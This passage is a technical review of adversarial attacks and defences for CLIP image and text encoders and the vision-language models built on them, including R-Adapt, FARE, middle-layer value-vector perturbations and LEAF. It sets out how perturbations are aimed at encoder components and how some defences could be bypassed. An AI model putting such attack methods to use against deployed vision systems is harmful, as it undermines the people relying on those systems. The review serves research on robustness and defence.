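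There is good evidence that attacks on ordinary CLIP consist largely of such high-frequency patterns. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* removed progressively more fine detail from 1,000 ImageNet pictures. CLIP's features stayed much the same for clean pictures and pictures with random noise, but changed abruptly for attacked pictures. Attacks confined to low frequencies needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks did at 2/255. This explains why a low-pass embedding would disrupt an attack made for ordinary CLIP. An attack made for FARE could shift towards whichever frequencies FARE still transmits, though it would presumably need a larger budget.

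The other proposed mechanism is in the first attention step. In ordinary CLIP, the class token's attention follows the outlines and textures of objects, whereas in FARE it concentrates on bright, featureless areas, often in the background. Nie and colleagues compared the first attention step's outputs for 500 random pictures with its output for a plain white image. The average cosine similarity was 0.37 in ordinary CLIP and 0.95 in FARE. In a further test with 300 ImageNet pictures, the outputs for two unrelated pictures had a similarity of 0.37 in ordinary CLIP, 0.98 in TeCoA and 0.985 in FARE.

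An attention step that gives nearly the same output for every picture, including perturbed ones, cannot add much distortion. Its output is not completely constant, since a similarity of 0.95 leaves room for a component at right angles that is 31% as long as the whole output. This lack of variation may also help explain the CKA result, because CKA removes whatever all the pictures share.

Nie and colleagues suggest that white regions are useful because a change of a few intensity levels is negligible beside a pixel value near 255. That explanation seems incomplete, because the patch embedding turns a given perturbation into the same initial distortion whether the patch is white or dark. White areas might still be safer because an attacker cannot push a pixel above 255, or because layer normalisation would dampen the distortion if white patches produced tokens with larger values. The paper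 does not test either possibility.

Nie and colleagues also used Shapley values to estimate how much each attention head in the first block contributed to robustness. A head's Shapley value is its average effect on the result across different combinations of the other heads. On attacked Caltech256 pictures, the heads with the highest values were those that attended most to plain white regions. The researchers call this causal evidence. It is more direct than attention maps, although it also depends on how they produced the attacked pictures.

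### R-Adapt: a slight blur and a fixed attention output

R-Adapt leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged and imitates the two mechanisms from outside. A Gaussian filter first weakens the fine detail in the picture:

x̃ = F⁻¹( F(x) · exp(−D² / 2D₀²) )

D is a pattern's distance from zero frequency, and D₀ is the cutoff, usually 40. In a 224×224-pixel image, the finest pattern along one axis has D = 112. With D₀ = 40, the filter keeps 88% of a pattern's strength at D = 20, 61% at D = 40, 14% at D = 80 and 2% at D = 112.

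The other component changes the first attention step. If h is the step's normal output, R-Adapt substitutes

ĥ = αA + βh

where A, the "robustness anchor", is a table of fixed numbers with the same shape as h. For ViT-L/14 that means 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The same table serves for every picture.

The default for most versions is α = 1.2 and β = 0. With β at zero, h disappears from the formula, and the output of the first attention step is the constant 1.2A whatever the picture shows. In the notation of the residual connection, z′ = z + 1.2A. When the clean run is subtracted from the perturbed one, the constant cancels:

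Δz′ = Δz

Because its output is fixed, the first attention step adds no distortion, but any distortion already in the patch tokens continues along the residual connection. The class token therefore leaves block 1 with no information about the picture and no distortion, and first receives both in block 2. The encoder loses one of its 24 rounds of mixing between patches, and the patches receive a fixed adjustment instead.

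Nie and colleagues describe three ways to obtain A:

- The training-free version feeds a plain white image to ordinary CLIP and stores the output of the first attention step.
- The model-guided version does the same with a robust model such as FARE, then puts the stored output into ordinary CLIP.
- R-Adapt+ starts from ordinary CLIP's response to white and adjusts A by gradient descent, so that CLIP classifies 2,000 attacked ImageNet pictures correctly. This takes ten epochs.

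R-Adapt+ uses α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, so it keeps a fifth of the normal attention output and a fifth of its distortion. The training-free version uses α = 1.2 and β = −0.8, so it subtracts most of the normal attention output. Nie and colleagues say the negative weight is meant to suppress fragile low-level features when no robust model is available to supply the anchor.

### Results on classification and on chatbots

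The table gives average accuracy over the 16 datasets, which range from general objects to satellite images and tissue samples. TGA, a third fine-tuning method, keeps the model's attention close to the original CLIP's.

| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.8% | 48.7% | 48.2% |
| TGA | 56.3% | 53.8% | 52.6% | 50.2% |
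| FARE | 56.2% | 54.6% | 53.3% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, training-free | 66.2% | 58.8% | 54.1% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt, anchor from FARE | 64.5% | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.6% |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0% | 63.1% | 60.5% | 57.2% |

On these figures, R-Adapt+ beats FARE by 10.8 points on clean pictures and 4.4 points at 4/255, and it trains on 2,000 pictures instead of 1.28 million. The training-free version matches TeCoA's robust accuracy. The attack is APGD with the cross-entropy loss. Nie and colleagues label these results "AutoAttack" in their main table, but they report AutoAttack's other components separately, so they give no figure for the share of pictures that withstood all four attacks.

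In an ablation on Caltech256, the filter alone raised robust accuracy from 0 to 57.5%, the anchor alone raised it to 44.2%, and the two together raised it to 82.5%. Clean accuracy fell only from 88.1% to 86.9%. Combining them helped more on Food101, where robust accuracy was 30.3% with the filter, 16.3% with the anchor and 71.3% with both. However, using both lowered clean accuracy by ten points on Food101 and by nearly nine on the satellite images of EuroSAT. Nie and colleagues explain the combined effect through the residual connection, saying that the anchor controls what the first attention step adds and the filter cleans the signal that bypasses that step.

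They report no test with a random constant in place of A, and none with the anchor in a later block. Both tests would help show whether the first block is special. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), a later defence that edits a single layer of CLIP when a picture arrives, suggests that it may not be. Its robust accuracy was highest when the edit was at layer 6 and considerably lower when it was earlier or later, although clean accuracy hardly varied. The two defences make different kinds of edit, so the best depth for one need not be the best for the other.

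The sweeps over the number of training images, the number of epochs, α and D₀ used four of the 16 test datasets. If Nie and colleagues chose their settings from those sweeps, the reported averages will be slightly inflated.

R-Adapt+ also works in large vision-language models. Nie and colleagues attacked 300 photographs with V-Attack, their group's own attack on the value vectors inside the image encoder, at the large budget of 16/255. An answer counted as correct if it identified the original object. Without a defence, LLaVA captioned 21.3% of the attacked pictures correctly and answered 22.6% of questions about them correctly. R-Adapt+ raised these scores to 38.7% and 36.3% when its anchor was trained on pictures attacked at 4/255, and to 85.3% and 79.4% when the training pictures were attacked at 16/255. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 98% or above.

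For Qwen3-VL, whose image encoder has a different design, the training budget made little difference. Captioning accuracy rose from 28.7% to between 73.3% and 76.7%, and question-answering accuracy from 37.9% to between 71.3% and 73.8%. With 300 pictures, each captioning score has a margin of error of about five points, so the differences between anchors are within the noise. The improvement over no defence is far too large to be noise, but as with the classification results, how to interpret it depends on whether the attack took the defence into account.

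### Robust accuracy that hardly falls as the budget grows

The robust accuracies in the table fall strangely little as the attack gets stronger. The perturbation limit is four times as large at 4/255 as at 1/255, yet FARE loses only 1.8 points and TeCoA only 0.6. Under C&W, another standard gradient-based attack, FARE scored 54.6% at 1/255 and 54.5% at 4/255. In a test of matching photographs to captions, FARE ranked a correct caption first for 78.3% of clean pictures and 77.3% of those attacked at 4/255.

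Schlarmann and colleagues, who developed FARE, got very different results. The average accuracy of their ViT-L/14 version trained at 4/255 fell from 61.1% on clean pictures to 45.9% at 2/255 and 32.4% at 4/255, across 13 datasets. Their full evaluation adds ImageNet to those 13, and twelve of its datasets are also among Nie and colleagues' 16. On these twelve, the model averaged 60.7% clean and 32.0% at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues ran APGD with two different losses and 100 steps for each, which is a harder test than APGD with one loss, but a second loss seems unlikely to account for most of a 20-point gap.

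Results on a smaller encoder diverge even more. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, FARE scored 61.4% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 61.2% on attacked ones, and 92.0% on both for STL10. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) found that an attack lowered FARE's accuracy from 74.4% to 20.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.7% to 59.6% on STL10. The clean accuracies suggest that the two groups tested different versions of FARE, but a difference in training would hardly eliminate the attack's effect.

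The researchers may have computed each perturbation against ordinary CLIP and then shown the same perturbed picture to every other model, which would explain these numbers well. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this kind of transfer using CIDEr, which scores a caption by its overlap with captions that people wrote. With FARE's encoder, LLaVA scored 102.4 on clean photographs and 40.9 on photographs perturbed with full access to the model. It scored 105.3 on photographs perturbed against LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, which could exceed the clean score because the two tests used different numbers of photographs. So attacks made for ordinary CLIP barely affect FARE, even though direct attacks with the same perturbation budget do considerable damage.

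Other details point the same way:

- Some models did better under attack than without it. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, TeCoA identified 5.2% of clean aircraft pictures and 7.9% of attacked ones. A direct attack raises the loss on the correct answer, so it should very rarely turn wrong answers into right ones.
- The length of training had an implausible effect on Caltech256. After 20 epochs instead of ten, the robust accuracy of R-Adapt+ was 89.5%, which is higher than ordinary CLIP's accuracy on clean pictures.
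- APGD was designed to improve on PGD, but it did less harm to R-Adapt. At 4/255, the training-free version scored 48.4% under APGD and 39.2% under PGD. Perturbations that fit ordinary CLIP more closely might transfer less well to a modified network.

The first two anomalies could arise because PGD uses the correct label to compute a perturbation, which therefore carries some information about that label. The perturbation pushes the network it was made for away from the correct answer, but it may push a different network towards it, and an anchor trained on such pictures may even learn to exploit this. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* reports that its defence was sometimes more accurate on strongly attacked pictures than on clean ones, and similarly suggests that the attacked pictures may contain information about where the decision boundary lies.

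None of this proves that the attacks were reused. Nie and colleagues do not say which model they used to compute the test perturbations. Their project page for *What Makes VLMs Robust?* has the same averages but no description of the procedure, and in mid-March 2026 the *R-Adapt* code repository contained only a notice that the code was coming soon.

The training of R-Adapt+ gives a partial clue. Its objective minimises the loss on a given set of attacked pictures, without the inner maximum used in ordinary adversarial training. For Qwen3-VL, the paper describes generating all 2,000 of these pictures before training the anchor. An anchor trained this way learns to counter perturbations made for a model without the anchor, so it should do well on similar perturbations but may do much worse against an attacker who responds to it.

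Such an attacker would need no special technique, because the filter is linear and the anchor is constant, so gradients pass through both. The filter would weaken the attack without making it hopeless. At D = 60 it keeps about a third of a pattern's strength, so a perturbation of 4/255 would reach the encoder at roughly 1.3/255, and ordinary CLIP scores only 1.6% at 1/255. The comparison is rough, because an attack on unfiltered CLIP can also use the finest patterns, but it suggests that a direct attack would do far more damage than the table shows.

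Nie and colleagues did run Square Attack, which does not use gradients. R-Adapt+ scored 63.3% against it at 4/255. But undefended CLIP scored 17.6%, compared with zero under PGD, so this was a weak test.

### Two readings of the replacement experiment

If Nie and colleagues attacked each hybrid directly, the experiment strongly supports their conclusion. FARE's patch embedding and first attention step would be limiting distortion even when the attack was optimised against them, leaving too little for the ordinary blocks above to amplify. A defence could then reasonably concentrate on these two parts. This would not explain why FARE did so much better in these tests than in its creators' own.

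If the experiment reused perturbations made for ordinary CLIP, the curve would measure how often they stop working when layers are replaced. Each perturbation fits one particular chain of matrices. Replacing the patch embedding changes the initial distortion, δE, before it reaches the first block, and the later blocks may no longer amplify it. The 55.0% would then reflect a single change near the input, which might not require robust weights. On the same dataset, the Gaussian filter had a similar effect with CLIP's original weights, reaching 57.5%. NeuroShield-ViT's success at layer 0 raised the same doubt.

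The flat part of the curve would also be weaker evidence about how much robustness the deep layers could provide, because once a reused perturbation has stopped working, later swaps have almost no errors left to correct. A useful control would be to swap in a patch embedding from a CLIP model fine-tuned only on clean pictures. If that also restored many correct answers, the better explanation would be that the swap disrupts the perturbation.

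If the perturbation has little effect, the decline on unfamiliar datasets also means something different. Robust accuracy would be close to clean accuracy, so the parallel fall on Flowers102, Food101 and StanfordCars would be a single finding about clean accuracy. FARE's deep layers recognise unfamiliar classes less well than CLIP's original ones under either reading, because clean accuracy does not depend on the attack. This is a good reason to leave the deep layers unchanged if a defence can succeed without them.

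The CKA comparison, the change in the embedding's frequency response and the similarity to a white image remain valid because they describe how fine-tuning altered the models and don't require an attacked test image. It is still uncertain how much of FARE's robustness comes from these early changes.

### Vision transformers fine-tuned on blur and noise

In June 2026, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a ViT-Base on 10,000 pictures corrupted with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise at one of three strengths, and tested each copy on 1,000 new ones. Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%.

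Besides tracking the probability of the right class, they recorded the first layer at which that class ranked highest. This layer came earlier in the fine-tuned models than in the original, and the difference was larger for blur than for noise. The result resembles Nie and colleagues' account only superficially, because fine-tuning changed the whole network and the measurement cannot identify which layers were responsible. The averages also cover only pictures for which a model ranked the right class highest at some layer, and that set can differ between models. The measurement concerns the class decision rather than low-level features, so it does not contradict the finding that robust CLIP extracts edges and textures later than usual.

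Other results from Gao and colleagues suggest a fairly narrow change. Tuning on blur did not help with noise, or the reverse, and neither had much effect on clean pictures. They also trained sparse autoencoders near the end of the network and compared the learned features of each clean picture with those of its corrupted copy. Fine-tuning barely changed the distribution of similarities.

Blur and noise are not attacks, although the study has "adversarial" in its title. A model can learn to recognise blurred pictures earlier and still have no defence against a perturbation computed to mislead it.

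## Attacks aimed at the middle of the image encoder

NeuroShield-ViT and R-Adapt both work at or near the first block, but an attacker may gain more by attacking deeper layers. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) compared attacks on different parts of the image encoder in three large vision-language models. The models' answers changed most often when the attack disturbed the value vectors in the middle layers.

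Attacks on the image encoder usually target its final output. *VEAttack* (2025), for example, distorts the final patch tokens because the language model usually takes those as input, not the class token. Kim and colleagues asked whether some component inside the encoder would be a better target. Of the four questions about distortion, they address which part of the model is most effective to attack.

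### Sixteen targets in each encoder

Kim and colleagues targeted four components of attention: queries, keys, values and attention weights. They targeted each component in the early, middle or late layers of each encoder, or in all layers together, which gave 16 combinations. For each combination, they searched for the perturbation that turned the component furthest from its direction on the clean image, on average over a large set of ImageNet pictures. The search used only the image encoder, with no text or language model.

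Every perturbation was universal, meaning the same pattern was added to every picture. The budget was 16/255, four times the 4/255 common in tests of CLIP.

The first of their two measures is the representation robustness (RR) score:

RR = average of cos( h(x + δ), h(x) )

Here h is the language model's last-layer hidden state at the final input token. By that point the model has processed both the picture and the question, and this state determines how the answer begins. Lower scores mean a larger effect.

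The second measure is how often the answer changes. Kim and colleagues asked each model to name the main object in 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with and without the perturbation. They converted both answers into vectors with CLIP's text encoder and counted the attack as successful if their cosine similarity fell below a threshold. A switch from "dog" to "Maltese" should therefore not count as a success. The main results for this task use two thresholds, 0.9 and a stricter 0.8.

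This success rate is above zero even without an attack, because a model may answer the same question differently the second time. At the 0.9 threshold, the share of answers on clean pictures that counted as changed was 9.4% for LLaVA-1.5, 3.5% for InstructBLIP and 20.4% for Qwen2.5-VL.

### The effect of depth on value vectors

The three models have different image encoders. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP, InstructBLIP uses a later variant called EVA-CLIP, and Qwen2.5-VL uses one that its developers trained from scratch. Perturbations aimed at the value vectors had these success rates:

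| Layers targeted | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 65.5% | 62.7% | 90.3% |
| Middle | 93.6% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| Late | 36.2% | 66.4% | 91.6% |
| All | 21.8% | 40.5% | 88.9% |

The middle layers stand out most clearly in LLaVA-1.5. Its RR score was 0.410 when the attack targeted middle-layer values, and no other combination brought it below 0.757. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, the score was 0.398 for middle-layer values and at least 0.892 for every other combination.

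Kim and colleagues then varied the position and width of the range of targeted layers. For CLIP they settled on layers 14 to 17 of 24, just past the middle. In a larger test on 5,000 pictures, with the threshold at 0.9, a perturbation aimed at these layers changed 96.1% of LLaVA-1.5's answers, compared with 26.9% for one aimed at the encoder's final output. The 26.9% probably understates what output attacks can do, because they were designed to compute a new perturbation for each picture and Kim and colleagues adapted them to use one pattern for all.

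### Why the middle values matter, and why aiming everywhere works less well

Kim and colleagues explain the result by what each part of the encoder does. Early layers process local details, middle layers do most of the combining, and late layers work on the combined information. The value vectors carry the content being combined, so disturbing them in the middle layers can change the meaning of the whole picture before it reaches the language model.

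They did not test this explanation directly, but the attention formula supports the part about values. Suppose a perturbation adds the same vector c to every token's value. Each token's attention weights add up to one, so every weighted average also shifts by c. If the perturbation instead adds the same vector to every key, each query's scores all change by the same amount. This does not affect the softmax output, so the keys can move a long way without changing the result of attention.

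The distorted values look like the first case. Kim and colleagues plotted them with one row per token and one column per dimension. In layer 23 of CLIP, attacked pictures produced vertical stripes, meaning that nearly all tokens had high values in the same dimensions. The stripes hardly varied from picture to picture, so the perturbation had evidently replaced much of the information about each picture with a fixed pattern.

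The poor results from targeting all layers are more surprising, since those layers include the vulnerable ones. Kim and colleagues say that some components are robust, so including them dilutes the attack. The search maximises the average change over the targeted layers, whether or not those changes affect the answer. For example, a perturbation that changes 16 layers by 0.3 each without affecting the answer raises the 24-layer average by 0.2. One that affects the answer by changing eight layers by 0.5 each raises the average by only 0.17, so the search selects the first.

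Every test used the same budget, so the all-layer search could also have found the perturbation that worked well against the middle layers. Its 21.8% success rate in LLaVA-1.5 therefore reflects the goal of the search and how well it ran, not any protection from the extra layers. The 36.2% for late layers is also hard to interpret, because neither measure records how far the targeted component moved. Values in late layers may be hard to disturb with a universal pattern, the disturbance may have little effect on the language model, or the search may have stalled.

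### Exceptions within the same results

Kim and colleagues describe the middle layers as the most vulnerable for all four components, but their figures for LLaVA-1.5 contradict this. On a classification task, attacks on the model's queries succeeded 60.7% of the time in early layers and 35.8% in middle layers. For keys, the rates were 81.4% and 48.0%. The early layers were also the most vulnerable by RR score on this task, although on VQAv2 the keys were slightly more vulnerable in the middle layers.

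In InstructBLIP, attacks on every component worked best in the middle layers, but attacking the values was not clearly more effective than attacking the queries or keys. Attacks on middle-layer queries, keys and values succeeded 92.3%, 91.5% and 93.7% of the time, respectively. With 1,000 pictures, each rate has a margin of error of nearly two percentage points, so their order could easily be due to chance.

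In Qwen2.5-VL, the depth at which the values were attacked made little difference. The middle layers led the early and late ones by only about five points, and on VQAv2 the RR score was marginally lower for late values than for middle ones. Attacking the middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL also gave little advantage over attacking the final output. Its VQAv2 score fell from 78.8 to 42.8 with the middle-layer perturbation and to 45.7 with the output one. The difference was much larger for LLaVA-1.5, whose score fell from 80.0 to 0.3 with the middle-layer perturbation and to 72.1 with the output one.

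Even the least effective of the 16 targets changed 55.8% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers. The results tables don't include a random pattern of the same size for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this effect came from aiming the disturbance at a target and how much from its size.

The link between lower RR scores and higher success rates is also less consistent than Kim and colleagues say. In LLaVA-1.5, attacks on middle-layer keys had a lower score than attacks on early attention weights (0.825 against 0.884), meaning they moved the hidden state further, but they changed fewer answers (48.0% against 65.8%). Scores from different models are not comparable either. Attacks on middle-layer values gave Qwen2.5-VL a score of 0.856, more than twice LLaVA-1.5's, but changed slightly more answers in Qwen2.5-VL.

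All 16 comparisons used the large budget and a universal pattern, and both could affect the ranking. A universal pattern has to exploit something the encoder does with nearly every picture. A perturbation computed for one picture can also exploit features that only that picture activates, and those may be easier to reach in late layers. Kim and colleagues report that their final attack still had a meaningful effect at 8/255, but they did not compare layers at that budget.

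### Later evidence on values and depth

Later studies support the choice of value vectors better than the choice of middle layers. *V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computed a separate perturbation for each picture to make a model mistake one object for another, such as a dog for a cat. It targeted the value vectors in the encoder's last block, and did better on every model tested than an otherwise identical attack on the patch tokens.

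Nie and colleagues scored a full substitution as 1 and a partial one as 0.5. On LLaVA-1.5, targeting the last block gave an average score of 0.554 for captions and 0.542 for answers to questions. Targeting the last four blocks raised these to 0.640 and 0.653. They did not try early or middle blocks, which might work better still. But their results show that late values can be a good target when the attacker adapts the perturbation to the picture, and that adding layers does not always dilute an attack.

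Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, borrowed the idea of targeting values to improve CroPA, an attack that forces a model to give a chosen answer whatever the question. They generated a reference picture of the chosen answer and pushed the attacked picture's values towards the reference's. CroPA's success rate rose from 84.3% to 96.9% on BLIP-2 and from 82.3% to 92.7% on OpenFlamingo.

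This is weaker support than it appears. Mittal and colleagues took the middle-to-late layers from Kim and colleagues' first version without trying other depths. They also tested a different improvement, which started the search from a perturbation that matched the encoder's final output to that of a reference picture. This raised the success rate for the same chosen answer on BLIP-2 to 92.6%, so much of the gain may come from having a reference picture at all.

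An independent test of the first version of the universal perturbation found no particular advantage over other existing attacks. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline in tasks where a model receives several pictures and the attacker can alter only some of them. At 12/255, it succeeded 56.9% of the time on Mantis-CLIP, the model on which they had computed the perturbations. Five other existing attacks succeeded between 51.7% and 57.6% of the time, and the benchmark's 217 questions are too few to distinguish these results. The team's own attack, which works through the language model, succeeded 73.4% of the time.

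When Ishmam and colleagues applied the same perturbations to other models, the one based on values succeeded 48.4% of the time on Qwen-2.5, compared with 63.8% and 65.5% for two other universal attacks. Kim and colleagues claim good transfer only between models that share an image encoder, so this result does not contradict them. But it suggests that the weakness in the middle layers is specific to particular encoders, and that no single pattern can exploit it in every model.

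### An attack that works from the first block

The best depth also depends on the attacker's aim. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) uses perturbations to protect privacy by hiding one object from a model while leaving the rest of the picture recognisable. The method reduces other tokens' attention to the object's patches and shrinks those patches' value vectors, from the first block to a chosen depth.

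In LLaVA, targeting the first block alone cut object detection from 100% of pictures to 1.7%. In InstructBLIP, targeting the first block cut detection to 6.0% but badly degraded the pictures. Targeting the first 24 blocks cut it to 10.5% with much less visible damage. With 32 blocks, the attack largely failed, and InstructBLIP detected 79.1% of the objects.

That failure resembles the dilution in Kim and colleagues' all-layer test, but Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute it to how attention changes with depth in the EVA-CLIP encoder. Tokens attend mainly to themselves and their neighbours until about block 24. After that, a token no longer represents a single patch, so suppressing it does not remove a specific object. The 32-block perturbations were also almost invisible, which suggests that the search made little progress, not that the deeper layers resisted a strong disturbance.

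The better component to target also changed with depth. In the first block of LLaVA, targeting only the attention weights cut detection to 7.0%, while targeting only the values left it at 58.3%. Over the first 24 blocks of InstructBLIP, targeting the values worked better: the detection rate was 10.6%, compared with 28.6% for attention weights.

These tests did not limit the perturbation's size, so their success rates cannot be compared with those at 16/255. With a limit of 20/255, InstructBLIP still detected 39.6% of the objects. Hiding an object is also a different task from changing a model's answer about a whole picture. Even so, early layers clearly gave the attacker enough control in these tests.

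### JPEG compression and defences before the middle layers

A perturbation aimed at the middle layers is still added to the pixels. Kim and colleagues tested whether JPEG compression, which discards some fine detail, would weaken it. With mild compression (quality 90 out of 100), the attack's success rate fell from 96.1% to 49.3% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 94.1% to 71.3% on InstructBLIP, but only from 96.4% to 88.5% on Qwen2.5-VL.

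The LLaVA-1.5 result shows that a defence need not act in the layers that the attack targets. Compression changes the distortion before the first block, which can leave layers 14 to 17 with much less of it to pass on. The same reasoning applies to R-Adapt, which improved LLaVA's captions under V-Attack even though V-Attack targets the last block. Nie and colleagues' finding that adversarial fine-tuning makes its most useful changes in shallow layers is therefore compatible with a weak point in later layers.

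Compression is an unreliable defence, however. Nearly half of LLaVA-1.5's answers still changed, even though the perturbation had not been designed to survive compression. An attacker who expected JPEG could approximate it during the search. Nie and colleagues found that stronger compression, at quality 75, made almost no difference to V-Attack on LLaVA-1.5. The captioning score went from 0.504 to 0.517 and the question-answering score from 0.453 to 0.446. V-Attack randomly crops and resizes the picture during its search, which may favour patterns that survive later processing. A slight blur reduced the scores somewhat more, to 0.417 and 0.379.

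The more direct defence would protect the middle-layer values themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest this in their conclusion but did not build or test it, and no other group appears to have published such a defence as of December 2026.

An attacker might get around a defence that protects the middle-layer values by targeting other components. In LLaVA-1.5, perturbations aimed at early keys changed 81.4% of answers, and those aimed at middle-layer attention weights changed 88.3%. In Qwen2.5-VL, attacks on early values, late values and middle-layer queries each had success rates above 90%. Some of these perturbations may work by disturbing the middle-layer values indirectly, in which case the defence would weaken them too. To find out, researchers would have to repeat these attacks with the middle-layer values held at their clean state, then run new attacks designed against the protected model.

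## Whether the image encoder or the text encoder needs the defence

JPEG compression, R-Adapt and a possible defence of the middle-layer values all protect the image encoder, because they counter attacks that alter the image. CLIP also has a text encoder, and an attacker may be able to distort its output by editing a sentence. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, argue that the text encoder needs its own defence. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, found that CLIP became less robust when they trained the text encoder as well as the image encoder. The attackers in the two studies control different inputs, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

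### Why a sentence is harder to attack than a picture

An attacker can shift every pixel value in a picture slightly without a viewer noticing, and because pixel values are nearly continuous, PGD can follow the gradient in small steps. To alter the word "bear" in a sentence, however, an attacker has to insert, delete or replace a whole character, which a reader can see. The attacker also usually has to search through possible edits instead of following a gradient. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, likewise describe images as far more susceptible to manipulation than the discrete tokens of text.

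An attacker has far fewer possible changes to choose from when editing one character of a sentence than when slightly altering an image. In a 60-character sentence, a single edit can replace or delete any of the 60 characters or insert a new one in any of 61 gaps. With an alphabet of 100 characters, that gives roughly 12,000 variants, few enough for a computer to try them all. At a budget of 4/255, each of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 picture can take up to nine settings, so the number of possible pictures has more than 140,000 digits.

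Text attacks also have to preserve the meaning of the sentence. If one edit turns "grizzly bear" into "grizzly beer" and an image generator draws a beer, the image matches the edited prompt and is not an error. Attacks that swap whole words change the meaning more often. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 56.5% of such attacks did so, and they restrict their own work to edits of single characters.

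In ordinary zero-shot classification, the defender writes the class sentences, so an attacker cannot change them and the text encoder does not need to withstand spelling attacks.

### When the attacker can reach the text

The text encoder is exposed to attack whenever outsiders supply the text. Users write their own queries for image search and their own prompts for text-to-image generators. One such generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, encodes prompts with the text encoder of CLIP's ViT-L/14, and the larger SDXL adds a second text encoder. Captions can also come from strangers, for example when a company uses CLIP to filter captioned images collected from the web.

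CLIP can also classify text, with the usual roles of image and text reversed. The defender chooses one picture to represent each class, and CLIP assigns a sentence to the class whose picture it matches best. The pictures are fixed in advance, and the sentence is the input that an attacker can change.

Some of these threats are more realistic than others. A person searching for a photograph has no reason to sabotage their own query, so an attack on it mainly shows how much harm an unlucky typo could do. Attackers have a clearer motive to alter prompts and captions, such as getting a forbidden picture past a filter.

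### LEAF: training the text encoder on harmful typing errors

Abad Rocamora and colleagues call their method Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning (LEAF). The Levenshtein distance between two sentences is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. LEAF applies FARE's objective to text:

min over θ of the average of ( max over S′ within k edits of S of ‖f₀(S) − f(S′)‖² )

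Here f₀ is the original text encoder, f is the new one with weights θ, and S′ is an edited version of the sentence S. Training moves the new encoder's vector for S′ towards the original encoder's vector for S. FARE does the same for images, so both new encoders stay close to the original CLIP's vectors, and researchers can train them separately and then use them together.

The difficulty is finding a harmful S′ quickly enough. Charmer, an earlier attack partly by the same researchers, tests every position in the sentence and then tries the whole alphabet at the most promising ones. LEAF samples instead:

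1. Choose 50 positions at random and put a space in each, one at a time. Keep the position where this moves the sentence's vector furthest.
2. Try 50 random characters at that position and keep the most harmful one.
3. Update the encoder on the resulting sentence.

Every sentence therefore needs 100 trials, whatever its length, so a graphics processor can handle a whole batch at once. On a small CLIP model, attacking 128 sentences took 3.2 seconds with LEAF, compared with 15.2 seconds for the fastest version of Charmer and 118.2 seconds for the most thorough one. After one epoch of training, accuracy under attack was about 60% with all three.

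Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the final models on 80,000 captions for 30 epochs, with one edit per caption. They accepted an edit only if it reduced the number of dictionary words in the sentence, which rules out turning "bear" into "beer".

This restriction also affected image classification. Removing it made the text encoder slightly more robust but lowered CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures from 72.6% to 65.5%. When the training attack could make two unrestricted edits, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The text encoder supplies the class vectors for image classification, and these vectors moved closer together as the training attack grew stronger, probably because an encoder trained to ignore the difference between "bear" and "beer" also becomes worse at telling real class names apart.

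Training on ordinary typing errors gave more than half of the gain from training with the full attack search. A single random edit per caption raised accuracy on attacked news items by 9.9 points, compared with 18.7 points for the full search.

### What LEAF achieved in classification, search and image generation

The clearest test combines ordinary and robust versions of the ViT-L/14 image and text encoders. The robust image encoder is FARE, trained at 2/255. AG-News contains news items in four classes, and CLIP classifies each item by comparing it with one picture per class.

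| Robust encoders | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, pictures attacked at 2/255 | AG-News, clean | AG-News, one character edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text only | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Making one encoder robust helped only against attacks on that encoder's input, and the same was true for two larger versions of CLIP. Attacks on images did more damage than attacks on text. An invisible change to the picture reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy to zero, while editing one character of the text left it with well over half of its accuracy.

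LEAF gives only partial protection. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews labelled positive or negative, one edit cut the robust model's accuracy from 71.9% to 23.2%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The undefended model fell to 6.8%. These tests allowed edits that form new words, so some attacks may have changed the review's meaning.

Adversarial training also appears to work less well on text than on images. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured the squared distance an attack could move each encoder's output. LEAF roughly halved this distance for one-character edits, from 82.6 to 41.7, while FARE cut it by 93% for images attacked at 2/255, from 789.7 to 56.4.

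The image-search test used 1,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, as queries. The attack edited each query to bring its vector closer to that of an unrelated sentence, such as one about a pyramid. Ordinary CLIP ranked the right photograph first for 49.1% of the unedited queries and 30.7% of those with two edits. With both encoders robust, the figures were 48.7% and 40.2%. The largest model tested lost more accuracy on unedited queries when made robust, falling from 60.6% to 56.0%, but its score after two edits rose from 37.5% to 48.7%.

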